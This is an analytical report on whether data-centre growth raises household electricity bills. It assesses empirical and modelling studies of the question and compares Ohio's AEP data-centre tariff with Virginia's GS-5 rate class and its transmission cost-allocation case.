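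They find that 10% more data-centre capacity lowered household prices by about 0.4%, with a plausible range of roughly 0.1% to 1.2%. They also say that data-centre growth from 2019 to 2024 cut the average household's rate by 6%, but that figure relies on their estimate for the whole decade. Their separate estimate for 2019 to 2024 is half as large and implies a cut of about 3%.

The paper lists no outside funder. Watten and Blanford work at EPRI, a non-profit research institute that receives much of its money from utilities, and Bistline works at Watershed, a climate-software company.

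The instrument is only partly convincing. The highway plan is a fairly weak predictor of where data centres went. Economists often want a score of at least 10 on the standard test of an instrument's strength, and the plan scores 7.9 for the full period, though 21.6 for 2019 to 2024. This is the lesser concern, because the researchers also use a second test that remains valid when an instrument is weak.

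A more serious concern is that the highway plan may be related to electricity prices other than through data centres. Big, thinly populated states needed long highways, and many also have plenty of cheap land for wind and solar farms. The main estimate adjusts for population and economic output but not land area. The result was similar when the researchers allowed for new wind, solar, gas and storage projects, which partly eases this concern, but large and small states also differ in other ways.

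The 1947 plan also never changes, so this method compares states within a region, not the same state before and after its data centres arrived. It compares Virginia with the Carolinas, and Ohio with Kentucky and West Virginia. A state that had cheap power before 2015 can therefore look like evidence that data centres made power cheap. Texas is a region of its own, so it contributes almost nothing to the estimate despite its many data centres.

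When Watten and colleagues looked at changes from one year to the next, which removes permanent differences between states, they found no effect. The result was precise, with 10% more capacity changing household prices by less than about 0.02% in either direction. They suggest that the savings take years to appear. Another possible explanation is that their main estimate partly reflects older differences between states.

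The study is good evidence that data centres did not greatly raise household prices before 2025 in the states that hosted them, but much weaker evidence that they lowered those prices. It covers only customers who buy supply and delivery from the same company, which leaves out Ohio households that have switched to a competing supplier.

### A study of counties

One study of smaller areas found the opposite. A 2026 working paper from the Georgia Institute of Technology, which Beer and colleagues summarise, compared counties where a data centre opened between 2010 and 2024 with counties where none did. It covered the three years before and after each opening. Where the local utility served few other counties, household prices rose by 3.6% and industrial prices by 6.6%. Elsewhere the effect was weaker or too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

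The difference may arise because small utilities have fewer customers to share the cost of new equipment. But data centres may also have chosen counties that were already growing quickly. The typical data centre in the study needed only 10 MW, compared with 300 MW for Dominion's typical new one. The paper is a useful warning that a state average can hide local increases, but it provides little evidence about today's largest projects.

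In a study that the data-centre industry paid for, Beer and colleagues reviewed 11 studies, interviewed four experts and concluded that there was no clear relationship between growing demand and rising rates. However, their own calculation for PJM supports a substantial effect on households there. They attribute about half of the rise in the capacity price between 2024/2025 and 2025/2026 to growth in demand, mainly from data centres. Half of that rise would cost a home that draws 2 kW at the peak about $7 a month, which is close to the $10 implied by the market monitor's estimate.

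### PJM as the exception

DeCourcey and Saraswat also single out PJM. They work at Charles River Associates, the consultancy that reviewed PJM's forecasts. The Edison Electric Institute, a trade association for investor-owned utilities, commissioned their study. They used EIA data to compare household prices by state, then searched the accounts of utilities in the places with the biggest increases to see which costs had grown.

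The main cause of rate increases was more expensive wholesale power in New England and New York, and wildfires in California. Few large data centres are being built in either region, so DeCourcey and Saraswat conclude that data centres did not cause the steepest increases in the country. They make an exception for PJM, where they accept that expected data centre demand helped raise capacity prices and that some households will pay more as a result.

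Their figures also show why simply comparing states is misleading within PJM. The table covers seven states that lie almost entirely in PJM's region.

| State | Rise in household price over five years, per kWh | Do utilities generate most of their customers' power? |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 3.1¢ | Yes |
| West Virginia | 3.8¢ | Yes |
| Delaware | 4.5¢ | No |
| Ohio | 4.5¢ | No |
| Pennsylvania | 5.2¢ | No |
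| Maryland | 6.2¢ | No |
| New Jersey | 6.2¢ | No |

Virginia has by far the most data centres and the smallest increase. Prices rose more where households depend on the market for their power (see the last column), which seems a better explanation than data centres lowering bills. Capacity is only part of the reason, because the states where households depend on the market are also more exposed to gas prices. Rhodium Group, a research firm, attributes the increases in the Mid-Atlantic states to both.

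DeCourcey and Saraswat may nevertheless understate the effect on Dominion's customers. They put capacity charges at less than 1% of a Dominion bill, citing an August 2024 news report. In its 2025 rate request, Dominion sought to charge a typical household about $6 a month for capacity, or 4% of the July 2025 bill.

### Wholesale prices near data centres

In 2025, Bloomberg analysed wholesale prices instead of household rates and found steep increases over five years at many points on the grid near data centres. Wholesale prices measure the effect of new demand on the market more directly, because they respond within hours and do not depend on how regulators divide costs.

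Data centres cluster around large cities, where other demand is also high and power lines are often congested, so being near a data centre does not show that it caused the increase. The 2020 starting point also affects the size of the increase, because the pandemic had pushed down both electricity demand and gas prices. The analysis is a reason to look more closely at wholesale markets, but it cannot show how much of the increase data centres caused or how much of it reached households.

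### What a model of Texas predicts

The studies above all measured prices that customers or utilities had paid. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead used a computer model to estimate what would happen in Texas if every announced data centre were running by 2030. The researchers work at Oregon State University and the National Laboratory of the Rockies, and the US Department of Energy funded those at the laboratory.

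The researchers placed 371 projects, totalling 38.9 GW, on a simplified map of the Texas grid. The model found the cheapest combination of new power plants, batteries and lines to serve them, and calculated wholesale prices with and without the data centres. A second, more detailed model identified the power lines that would overload if another line failed. They estimated the cost of strengthening those lines and divided it among customers according to their electricity use at peak demand.

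In the model, using 2023 weather, household costs for May to October, when Texas uses the most electricity, rose by 1.64 cents per kWh. That is about $16 a month for a home using 1,000 kWh. Higher wholesale prices accounted for 1.12 cents of the increase and new transmission for 0.52 cents. The average wholesale price rose from $26.43 to $37.67 per megawatt-hour, which everyone paid.

The next table shows how the estimate changes with some of the main assumptions.

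| Assumption | Rise in household cost, per kWh |
|---|---|
| Main case, 2023 weather | 1.64¢ |
| Weather of other years from 2019 to 2022 included | 1.28¢ to 2.26¢ |
| Companies can build gas plants beside data centres | 0.92¢ |
| Data centres pay no share of the new transmission | 1.87¢ |

Location is one of the most important factors. A gas plant next to a data centre reduces the need to move power across the state, and in the model it lowers wholesale prices much more than transmission charges. Letting data centres avoid paying for new lines adds only 0.23 cents, so rules about who pays for transmission address the smaller part of the problem in this model.

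The increase depends only partly on the assumption that every project opens. With only a quarter of the announced capacity, the wholesale part of the increase was still 0.67 cents, about 60% of the full effect. Once a grid needs new power plants, prices must rise enough to pay for them, whether it needs many or few.

Other assumptions affect the results more. The main estimate uses a simplified version of the rules that raise Texas prices when power is scarce. When Zhou and colleagues modelled those rules more closely, the wholesale part fell to 0.81 cents with 2023 weather but rose to between 2.34 and 2.89 cents with weather from the four earlier years. The model also leaves out winter and assumes that investors know future demand exactly. The researchers warn that their results are not forecasts of actual bills.

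The model also leaves out part of the savings households get from sharing fixed costs, because it holds distribution and other existing charges constant. Data centres cover about $820 million of the $2.7 billion a year that new transmission costs, or 30%. Under the same rule, they would also take on a large share of the cost of existing lines, which would lower everyone else's charges. The 1.64 cents therefore probably overstates the net effect on bills, even if the wholesale part is right.

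*AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026), from Princeton University, uses a simpler model in which prices depend heavily on how fast new supply is built. The model starts with a Texas wholesale price of $30 per megawatt-hour, which would double to $60 in ten years if nobody built any new supply. Its equations give only about $40 without data centres, assuming other demand grows by 3% a year. The price falls if supply grows fast enough, but investors may hold back because each plant they build lowers the price that all their plants earn.

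### Why the older evidence does not settle the question for PJM

The state and county studies mostly end in 2024, before the jump in PJM's capacity price reached bills in June 2025. Neither Wiser and colleagues nor Watten and colleagues could therefore measure its effect. DeCourcey and Saraswat's data run to October 2025, but they use twelve-month averages, so only the last five months include the higher price. Energy has also become more expensive since then, with PJM's average real-time price reaching $72.54 per megawatt-hour in 2026, 40.2% more than in the same period of 2025, according to MyChesCo's *PJM Power Costs Jump 50% as Data Centers Drive Capacity Surge*.

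A second problem, which more recent data will not solve, is that PJM's prices apply across state borders. For example, two states might share a capacity market, with all the data centres in one of them. If the data centres raised the cost of capacity by 1 cent per kWh in both states, but lowered the cost of wires by half a cent in the host state, rates would rise by half a cent in the host state and by a full cent in the other. A study comparing the two states would find that data centres lowered rates by half a cent, even though they raised rates in both.

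Watten and colleagues recognised this problem and tested whether data centres affected prices in neighbouring states. The highway plan was almost useless as an instrument for that test, scoring 0.7 when the usual minimum is 10, and the results were compatible with an effect of any size. Even a reliable test of neighbouring states would miss part of the effect, because the capacity market extends far beyond them.

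Total US electricity demand fell by an average of 0.3% a year from 2014 to 2020 and then grew by only 1.5% a year to 2024, so most grids could serve new customers with their existing plants. PJM has since run out of spare capacity.

The appendix to Watten and colleagues' paper explains why this matters in places like Ohio, where utilities buy power from the market. If they have no long-term contracts, the extra cost of a large increase in demand is:

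ΔD × p + D × Δp

Here ΔD is the new demand, p is the old price of energy and capacity, D is total demand including the new customers, and Δp is the rise in price. The first part is the cost of serving the new customers at the old price. The second is the extra amount all customers pay because the price rose. When there are plenty of spare plants, Δp is close to zero, and sharing fixed costs among more customers can lower rates. Supply was tight in PJM's 2026/2027 auction, and nearly all the extra cost came from the second part.

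The historical studies therefore mostly measured the benefit of sharing fixed costs when Δp was small, while the auction estimates measure Δp but leave out that benefit. Neither gives the net effect on a household bill in PJM since June 2025.

The monitor's estimate implies that data centres added roughly $10 a month to capacity costs in 2025/2026 for an Ohio home using 1,000 kWh a month, or about 1 cent per kWh. If the relationship Wiser and colleagues found between growth in electricity use and prices still held, use in Ohio would have to grow by about 17% to offset that, and probably by more for households, since the effect on their prices was weaker. Koomey found that growth has been concentrated in AEP Ohio's area, so a family in Dayton paid the higher capacity price with little or no growth in local sales to help cover the cost of local wires.

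## What has Ohio done to make data centres pay?

Ohio's main measure is a tariff (a published set of rates and contract terms) for large new data centres served by AEP Ohio, the utility for Columbus and other parts of the state. The tariff requires these data centres to pay for most of the power they reserve, even if they don't use it. The state commission approved it in July 2025, more than two years after AEP Ohio stopped connecting new data centres around Columbus.

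### The pause in central Ohio

AEP Ohio stopped signing agreements with new data centres in central Ohio in March 2023. The region imports its electricity over high-voltage lines, and the company thought those lines could not carry all the power developers wanted. Demand there peaked at about 4,000 MW, including 600 MW from data centres, according to the commission's order, which Walmart (2025) filed with regulators in Florida. Customers had already signed up for another 4,400 MW by 2030, including 4,000 MW for data centres. More than 50 customers then joined a queue with requests for over 30,000 MW.

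AEP Ohio's planners estimated that once demand passed 10,000 MW, another 1,500 MW might require a new extra-high-voltage line into the region, and another 4,500 MW would require three.

Technology companies and electricity suppliers questioned AEP Ohio's evidence and its pause on new data centres. Sidecat, an affiliate of Meta, complained that the only study AEP Ohio had produced was a one-page summary of three scenarios. Google objected that AEP Ohio had waited more than a year to formally tell the commission about the pause. A group of electricity suppliers pointed out that, in the same month it stopped taking new data centres, AEP Ohio had filed a long-term forecast showing almost no growth.

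The commission nevertheless accepted the pause as a reasonable temporary measure. It told AEP Ohio to end it once the new tariff took effect.

### Two rival settlements

AEP Ohio applied for the tariff in May 2024, and negotiations produced two competing settlements that October. Thirteen parties signed one, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Sidecat and the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's energy group, according to PUCO (2025). AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, Walmart and two other groups signed the other. One of those groups, the Ohio Energy Group, represents large industrial customers, so industry was divided.

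| Term | Technology companies' settlement | AEP Ohio's settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Any new customer above 50 MW, if AEP Ohio proves that the local grid is short of capacity | New data centres above 25 MW |
| Share of reserved power that counts in years 1 to 4 | 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% | 50%, 65%, 80%, 90% |
| Highest minimum demand | 75% to 85% of reserved power, depending on the contract | 85% of reserved power |
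| Contract length after up to four years of growth | 8, 10 or 12 years | 8 years |
| Leaving early | After year 5 with a one-year fee, or after year 7 or 9 with no fee, depending on the contract | Five years after the growth period, with a three-year fee |
| Reserved power a customer can pass to another | Up to 50% | Up to 25%, with more conditions |

The Data Center Coalition, the industry group, argued that weaker terms would still protect other customers. Its witness calculated that if 6,407 MW of new data centres paid for at least 60% of their reserved power for eight years, they would provide about $2.1 billion in today's money. A new high-voltage line would cost $1.2 billion over 40 years.

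AEP Ohio replied that the witness had allowed for only one line. If the region needed three at the same price, they would cost $3.6 billion, while even an 85% minimum would bring in only about $3 billion over eight years. The calculation leaves out anything data centres pay above the minimum or after the eight years, but it shows that whether the minimum covers the cost depends heavily on the number of lines.

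The Ohio Consumers' Counsel supported AEP Ohio's settlement and says in *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) that the technology companies' alternative would have shifted more costs onto households. The companies argued that their proposal was fairer because it treated all large customers alike and applied only where the grid was short of capacity. AEP Ohio objected that lines in one area affect the rest of the network, and that disputes over what counted as proof would slow its planning.

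The commissioners voted 5–0 for AEP Ohio's settlement on 9 July 2025, according to PUCO's *Minutes of the Commission Meeting* (2025). They made one change to help developers, allowing a financial sponsor to meet the credit requirements if it also signs the contract.

### What a new data centre must agree to

The tariff took effect on 23 July 2025 and covers new data centres above 25 MW and existing ones that expand by more than that. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* explains that a company cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a project into several smaller buildings at one location.

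A developer must own, lease or have an option on its site before requesting a study, which costs between $10,000 and $100,000. AEP Ohio then offers contracts, which the developer has 60 days to sign. If the developer later cancels the project or delays it by more than a year, it must repay everything AEP Ohio has spent on building for it. That obligation ends when the equipment is finished, and the minimum payments then replace it as protection.

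The contract lasts for a growth period of up to four years plus another eight years. AEP Ohio bills the customer each month for at least 85% of its highest demand in the previous 11 months, or for a minimum based on its reserved power, whichever is greater. For a site that has reserved more than 75 MW, the minimum based on reserved power is:

57.5 MW + (reserved power − 75 MW), up to 85% of reserved power

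The minimum reaches 85% of a site's reserved capacity only at about 117 MW, although people often call this an 85% rule. A site that reserves 30 MW has a minimum of 19.25 MW, or 64%.

Customers must also provide a guarantee or collateral worth half of their minimum charges for the whole contract, unless they have a strong credit rating and more than ten times that amount in cash. The largest technology companies can probably meet both conditions, so the requirement mainly affects smaller developers.

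The tariff also bars data centres from a pilot programme that bases a customer's transmission charges on its electricity use during one or a few peak hours. Commission staff warned that a data centre in the programme could avoid most or all of these charges by cutting its use at those times.

Data centres that had already signed agreements are exempt unless they expand by more than 25 MW, though AEP Ohio has warned that this exemption could change. The exemption covers 4,600 MW in central Ohio, of which 600 MW was already in use and 4,000 MW was under earlier agreements. This is nearly as much as developers there later signed up for under the tariff.

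### A 100 MW customer that uses half

Suppose a data centre reserves 100 MW but never uses more than 50 MW. Once its growth period ends, it is billed for at least 82.5 MW (57.5 MW plus 25 MW). At an illustrative delivery charge of $10 per kilowatt a month, it would pay $825,000 a month for delivery.

| Basis for the bill | Demand billed | Monthly charge |
|---|---|---|
| Actual use | 50 MW | $500,000 |
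| AEP Ohio's minimum | 82.5 MW | $825,000 |
| All reserved power | 100 MW | $1,000,000 |

The minimum costs the data centre an extra $325,000 a month, or $3.9 million a year. If AEP Ohio needs the full $1 million a month to pay for equipment it built for this site, the minimum reduces the monthly shortfall from $500,000 to $175,000. Other customers could still have to cover that $175,000.

The technology companies' settlement would have set this customer's minimum at 75 to 79 MW, which is not much lower. The two settlements differed more in which customers they covered and how easily those customers could leave.

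Under AEP Ohio's terms, the data centre can leave its contract five years after its growth period ends if it pays 36 months of minimum charges, or $29.7 million. The contract would then have three years left, so the exit fee equals the minimum charges the data centre would have paid by staying.

The protection weakens once the contract ends. Customers pay for high-voltage lines over several decades, but the longest initial contract is 12 years. If a data centre closes in its thirteenth year and nobody replaces it, other customers may have to pay for much of the equipment.

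### Why only data centres?

Ohio law bars utilities from charging customers differently for the same service under substantially the same conditions. Technology companies and manufacturers argued that the tariff breaks this rule, because a factory that reserves 100 MW needs similar equipment to a data centre and may also use less power than it planned. They pointed out that AEP's sister companies in Indiana and West Virginia had agreed to terms that applied to all large new customers.

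The commission answered that the law allows different treatment if there is a reasonable basis for it. Data centres accounted for about 90% of the growth already under contract in central Ohio. Because they are all in one industry, a downturn or a breakthrough in computer efficiency could reduce demand at many sites at once. The commission also noted that data centres pay the same rates as other large customers, so one that accurately predicts its needs should pay no more than under the ordinary tariff.

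The risk of depending on one industry is a good reason to require stronger commitments from data centres. Some of the commission's other reasons are less convincing. It cited special tariffs in Idaho, Arkansas and Wyoming, but those were mainly for cryptocurrency miners, which can move their equipment much more easily than Google can move a data-centre campus. It also treated data centres' constant use as a burden, although steady demand makes fuller use of power lines than demand that peaks for a few hours.

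The tariff leaves out factories, so other customers do not have the same protection if a manufacturer reserves several hundred megawatts and then cancels. A tariff for all large customers would provide that protection, but it would also make Ohio less attractive to factories, which AEP Ohio wanted to avoid.

In early September 2025, the commission rejected requests from technology companies and manufacturers to reconsider its decision. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association appealed to the Ohio Supreme Court on 3 November, arguing that the tariff discriminates against large energy users, according to its *OMA Asks Ohio Supreme Court to Overturn PUCO's Discriminatory Rate Plan Decision* (2025). The tariff does not apply to factories, but the association fears that it sets a precedent for imposing similar terms on its members. The court was still considering the case in March 2026, according to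 The Center Square's *Power company's data center tariffs before Ohio Supreme Court* (2026).

### What happened to the requests

Before the tariff, developers had asked AEP Ohio for more than 30,000 MW. They paid for studies of 13,023 MW at 36 sites, then signed contracts for 5,642 MW, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. The contracted total was 81% below the original requests. AEP Ohio reported the result to the commission in February 2026.

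The first part of the fall is good evidence that many requests were speculative. More than half of the requested power dropped out before the developers paid for a study, which cost at most $100,000. That is less than four days of minimum charges for the 100 MW customer in the example. A company with firm plans for a large data centre would probably not give up its place in the queue over such a small fee. However, some developers may have dropped out because they lacked control of a site.

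The second part is harder to interpret, because developers then had to accept long contracts and large minimum payments. AEP Ohio says the tariff filtered out uncertain projects, as intended. The Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank in Columbus, warns in *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) that the tariff could drive data centres to other states. Both may be right, since strict terms can discourage serious developers as well as speculative ones.

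If a project moves elsewhere in PJM, AEP Ohio avoids building lines for it, but the project still adds to the demand that sets Ohio's capacity price. The 81% fall in requests therefore overstates how much the tariff reduced pressure on the regional market.

The remaining 5,642 MW is still large compared with AEP Ohio's peak demand from all its customers, which has ranged from 8,000 MW to 10,500 MW in recent years, according to WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court*. But it is only about half of what the company had expected the previous autumn, when it took 85% of the 13,000 MW under study and told PJM to plan for 11,100 MW (AEP, 2025). This is one reason manufacturers still distrust its forecasts.

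### Outside AEP Ohio's territory

The July 2025 order applies only to AEP Ohio. AES Ohio, Duke Energy Ohio and FirstEnergy's three Ohio utilities have their own tariffs and contracts, so a developer may face different terms near Dayton, Cincinnati or Cleveland. AES Ohio, for example, has used a federally approved contract that requires one data centre to pay for its connection immediately and for upgrades to existing lines over time.

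Commissioner Dennis Deters described the tariff as a response to a challenge specific to central Ohio, where growth had been fastest. But he said the same growth was happening across the PJM region, which made it a problem for federal regulators and legislators as well.

Different rules for different utilities make sense where one has spare lines and another does not, but they also encourage developers to seek the easiest terms. That could leave customers of a smaller utility with the risk that AEP Ohio's customers have avoided.

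### Default service and the capacity price

Data centres usually buy power from competing suppliers, but Ohio law lets them return to the default service that many households use. Suppliers bidding to provide that service have to allow for the chance that several hundred megawatts of new demand will arrive when market prices are high. They may therefore charge every default customer more, even if no data centre returns.

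The technology companies' 2024 settlement would have created a separate supply for large customers, but the commission left the issue for another case. *AEP Ohio Ordered to Protect Customers From Rising Energy Costs* (Ford, 2026) reports that the commission approved a similar protection in August 2026 at AEP Ohio's request. A data centre must now give 180 days' notice before returning to default service. AEP Ohio will buy the data centre's power separately and charge it the full cost, according to PUCO.

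This protects households from the cost of a data centre's sudden return, but not from its effect on PJM's capacity price. The data centre's separate supply still needs capacity from the same regional market, and Ohio's commission cannot set a lower price there for households.

Suppose PJM expected the 100 MW data centre in the earlier example to use 85 MW at the peak, but it used only 50 MW. At $325 per megawatt-day, capacity for the other 35 MW would cost about $4 million a year. The data centre's minimum payment to AEP Ohio goes towards delivery, not capacity, so other customers would bear most of that cost.

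The tariff can still help indirectly, by discouraging developers from reserving more than they need and so improving PJM's forecasts. But better forecasts don't offset the effect of the data centres that do open.

Terra Goodnight of Innovation Ohio, a progressive think tank, calls the tariff a "band-aid" because it does not address the supply shortage. In *Ohioans are Bankrolling Data Centers and Facing Skyrocketing Electric Bills*, Goodnight (2026) says data centres will add about $70 a month to an average family's bill. The criticism of the tariff is sound, but $70 looks too high for capacity alone. At the price already set for 2028/2029, all the capacity for a home that draws 2 kW at the peak will cost about $20 a month. Evans, in *Energy market watchers see Ohio electric bills rising*, attributes a $70 estimate for 2028 to the Natural Resources Defense Council and notes that the price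 cap was then due to expire. PJM has since extended the cap.

### House Bill 15 and the question of new power plants

Ohio's legislature has tried to increase the supply of electricity by encouraging private companies to build power plants. House Bill 15, the 2025 energy law that ended the coal subsidy, lowered taxes on new plants and sped up state permits. It also made it easier for large customers to get power from plants on or near their own sites. The law kept Ohio's utilities from owning power plants. The utilities had added many of their riders under plans that the law replaced with regular rate reviews.

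These changes could eventually help households if they add to the power supply. A data centre that generates its own power also needs less from the grid, provided its plant is reliable. But faster state permits do not shorten the waits for gas turbines and PJM connections.

Some utilities want states like Ohio to let them own power plants again. As in Virginia, this would partly shield customers from market prices but expose them to the cost of plants built for data centres that never open. A tariff requiring data centres to make minimum payments for power plants as well as delivery could reduce that risk, but AEP Ohio's current tariff covers only delivery.

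### Tax breaks, local bans and a new governor

Ohio asks data centres to pay more for the grid, but it also exempts them from sales tax to encourage them to build there. The exemption costs the state about $140 million a year, according to Goodnight. Legislators voted to end it, but Governor Mike DeWine vetoed the change.

Some communities have tried to keep data centres out altogether. In August 2026, the Ohio Supreme Court ordered the village of Ashville, south of Columbus, to send elections officials a petition for a vote on two data centres and a gas plant. The ruling did not guarantee a vote, according to Kasler (2026) in *Ohio Supreme Court rules on potential vote on two data centers*. In another case, the court refused to make Lordstown, in north-east Ohio, consider a project that a developer had submitted days before the village banned new data centres, according to Law360's *Ohio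 Justices Say Moratorium Ends Data Center Site Plan*.

A local ban can spare residents the noise and construction, but it does little to hold down their electricity bills if the data centre opens elsewhere in PJM.

The manufacturers have also taken their complaints to Amy Acton, who won the governorship in November 2026. They accuse the commission of being too deferential and have proposed changes, which it has resisted, according to The Times Leader's *Ohio utilities commission pushes back on manufacturing sector’s complaints* (2026). Ohio's governor appoints the five commissioners, so Acton will have a say in who decides the next data-centre cases.

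## What has Virginia done to make data centres pay?

Virginia's utility regulator, the State Corporation Commission, has issued two main orders on data centres. In November 2025 it created a rate class for Dominion's very large customers, with minimum payments from 1 January 2027 and 14-year contracts for new customers. On 31 July 2026 it told Dominion to charge new data centres for lines and substations that serve only them. The state legislature has also put a temporary tax on the energy that data centres use.

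Virginia has to deal with the risk of unneeded power plants as well as unneeded power lines, because Dominion builds its own plants and charges customers for them. Ohio's tariff only has to cover the risk of unneeded lines.

### The GS-5 rate class

The new class, GS-5, covers any customer that needs at least 25 MW at one site and has a load factor of 75% or more, according to the Virginia State Corporation Commission. Most data centres should meet the second condition, since their load factor is typically about 90%. A large factory that runs day and night would also be in the class, but one that runs a single shift would not. This makes Virginia's rules easier to defend than Ohio's against the complaint that they single out one industry.

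Each GS-5 customer reserves a certain amount of power. Dominion will bill it for at least 85% of that amount for transmission and distribution, and at least 60% for generation, even if it uses less. The lower figure for generation is partly justified, because Dominion can sell a power plant's spare output in PJM's market, while a substation built for one campus may have no other use. But the market price may not cover the plant's cost.

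The generation minimum also leaves out the capacity that Dominion buys through PJM. If a data centre uses much less power than it reserved, other customers could still have to pay for capacity that Dominion bought to serve it.

New customers must pay the generation minimum even if they buy their power from a competing supplier. Dominion had argued that it must build plants years in advance for large customers who might later switch suppliers, and the commission agreed. This reduces the risk, described in JLARC's 2024 study for the legislature, that other customers would have to pay for plants built for data centres that later left.

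The 14-year contracts apply to customers who sign up for new service from 2027. They include a growth period of up to four years. A customer that leaves early owes the minimum charges for the rest of the contract, unless another customer takes over its reserved power. Customers must also provide collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt, which Dominion can reduce by up to 70% for a company with good credit. Dominion releases one-fourteenth of the collateral each year.

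The 100 MW data centre in the Ohio example uses only 50 MW. At the same delivery charge of $10 per kilowatt a month, Dominion would bill it $850,000 a month instead of $500,000. Its collateral would start at $150 million, or $45 million with the largest credit reduction. If it left at the end of its ninth year, it would owe five more years of minimum charges, which is $51 million for delivery alone, compared with $29.7 million under AEP Ohio's tariff.

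However, with three years' notice, the customer can give up 20% of its reserved power at no cost, which would reduce the minimum demand it must pay delivery charges on from 85 MW to 68 MW. Other customers could then have to pay for equipment that Dominion built to supply the 20 MW given up. The customer can give up another 30% if someone else takes it over, which is less risky for other customers because the new customer pays.

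Dominion proposed most of these terms. Some customers wanted Dominion to calculate the minimum from a 12-month average, but the commission refused. It allowed exemptions for planned maintenance and gave existing customers one chance to reduce their reserved power without penalty before the new rules begin. It also accepted a proposal from Appalachian Voices, an environmental group, to strengthen the exit fee.

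### Virginia's terms compared with Ohio's

| Term | AEP Ohio | Dominion (GS-5) |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 23 July 2025 | 1 January 2027 |
| Customers covered | New data centres above 25 MW | Any customer of at least 25 MW with a load factor of at least 75% |
| Existing sites | Exempt unless they expand by more than 25 MW | Minimum payments apply, except to customers served since before 2016 |
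| Contract length | Up to 4 years of growth, plus 8 years | 14 years, including up to 4 years of growth |
| Minimum payment for delivery | Up to 85% of reserved power | 85% of reserved power |
| Minimum payment for generation | None | 60% of reserved power, excluding PJM capacity |
| Leaving early | Allowed five years after the growth period, with a three-year fee | Minimum charges for the rest of the contract |
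| Collateral | Half of all minimum charges, waived for the strongest companies | $1.5 million per MW, reduced by up to 70% for good credit |
| Giving up reserved power | Up to 25%, if another customer takes it | 20% at no cost, plus 30% if another customer takes it |

The treatment of existing sites may matter more than the difference in contract length. AEP Ohio's exemption covers 4,600 MW of data centres in central Ohio. Virginia exempts customers from before 2016. Most of the growth in Dominion's data-centre demand probably came after that, although some of it may have come from those exempt customers.

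Virginia also exempts some existing customers from only the generation minimum, mainly those already buying from a competing supplier at the start of 2025.

### How Dominion divides its costs

The November order did much less to change how Dominion divides its costs among customer groups. The commission largely accepted the company's proposed split of the base-rate increase, with adjustments by commission staff. It told Dominion to prepare three alternatives to its usual method, but only for the next rate review in 2027.

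Dominion's method, called average and excess, divides the cost of power plants partly by each group's average use and partly by how far its peak use exceeds that average. Data centres use power steadily, so they have little excess. Households have much more because their demand jumps in very hot or cold weather.

One of the alternatives will use each group's demand at the system peak in at least six months. Suppose households use 50 MW at the peak in August and 30 MW at the peak in April, while a data centre uses 10 MW at both. The data centre accounts for 17% of the August peak but 20% of the two peaks combined. Counting more months therefore tends to move costs from households to data centres.

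Dominion's cost study, which the commission cited in its order, suggests that data centres have been paying too little. It gives Dominion's 2024 profit from each customer group as a percentage of its investment in the equipment that serves that group. For the customers who will make up GS-5, the figure was 6.28% overall and 3.01% for transmission, the lowest of any group except outdoor lighting. For the rest of GS-4, the class that the GS-5 customers will leave, it was 20.75% overall and 22.41% for transmission.

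This result may be compatible with JLARC's finding that data centres were covering the cost of serving them, although the two seem to conflict. JLARC's consultant examined the whole class that contained most data centres, so high payments from smaller industrial customers could have hidden low payments from data centres. A separate class makes such differences visible, even before regulators change anyone's share of the costs.

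The 3.01% figure, however, is only a rough measure of a subsidy. Dominion calculated it with the average-and-excess method, but sets transmission rates by a different method that uses the peak in each of the 12 months. Some of the apparent underpayment may come from the difference between the methods.

The order also addressed a pricing option that can shift costs between customers. Some large users, often data centres, buy generation from Dominion at PJM's wholesale price instead of the standard rate. This can help other customers when Dominion is short of its own power, because the large users take on the risk of high market prices. But if the market price stays below the standard rate, too many large users may switch, leaving others to pay for Dominion's plants. The commission told Dominion to limit participation to the size of its shortfall in power or capacity.

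The commission forecast Dominion's spending on data centres in 2026 and 2027 using a scenario based on projects with signed service agreements or letters authorising construction. It rejected Dominion's higher forecast, but the company can recover reasonable extra spending later if growth is faster than expected.

The commission also ordered Dominion to submit for public review its process for connecting large customers. *Dominion prepares for 70,000 MW in data center demand* (JoJack, 2026) reports that, according to the company's February 2026 filing, data centres had requested 70,000 MW, nearly three times Dominion's record peak of 24,678 MW. Requests on that scale are a reason for clear rules about who gets connected first, though they are not a forecast of how much power data centres will use.

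Consumer and environmental groups welcomed parts of the November order. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2025) said the new class offered significantly better protection than the existing rules, but noted that the commission had rejected Appalachian Voices' method for setting the fixed monthly charge, which would have reduced household bills further. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group active in the counties where many data centres are being built, said the quickest way to help households would have been to make data centres pay for the lines that directly serve them. The commission left that question for its next case on transmission rates.

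### The dispute over power lines

That case began as Dominion's annual update to its transmission rider, through which it wanted to recover about $1.5 billion. It became a dispute over whether Virginia should apply a "but-for" test, which would make a data centre pay for any equipment that Dominion needed only because of that data centre.

The question of who should pay for transmission lines that serve data centres dates back to 2016. That year, Dominion acknowledged that a line to an Amazon data centre in Haymarket served that site and was not needed for the wider grid, according to the Piedmont Environmental Council's *State Corporation Commission Says Virginians Should Not Pay for Data Center Transmission* (2026). The State Corporation Commission did not decide then who should pay for the line.

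The most useful evidence for change came from commission staff, who testified that 25 of the 59 transmission lines Dominion had built since 2021 were directly related to particular data centres (Aton, 2026, *Virginia mulls shifting major grid costs to data centers*). Those 25 lines cost about $2.8 billion. Including lines indirectly related to data centres raised the total to $6.2 billion, about three-quarters of Dominion's spending on transmission lines.

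All of Dominion's customers repay the $2.8 billion over decades, so the article overstates the cost to Virginia residents by describing it as money they have already paid.

Andrew Major, an attorney for the commission, told the hearing that there was "a glaring cross-class subsidization" in favour of new large customers, whichever method Dominion used to divide its costs (DiGangi, 2026, *Virginia SCC weighs Dominion data center transmission cost allocation*). By his account, even a fair formula for sharing costs can produce an unfair result if the shared costs include equipment for one customer.

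Governor Abigail Spanberger's administration took the unusual step of joining the case to support the but-for test. Commission staff, the Piedmont Environmental Council and a group of electric cooperatives also supported the test, according to news coverage collected in the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Spanberger Calls on Data Centers to Pay for New Transmission Infrastructure* (2026).

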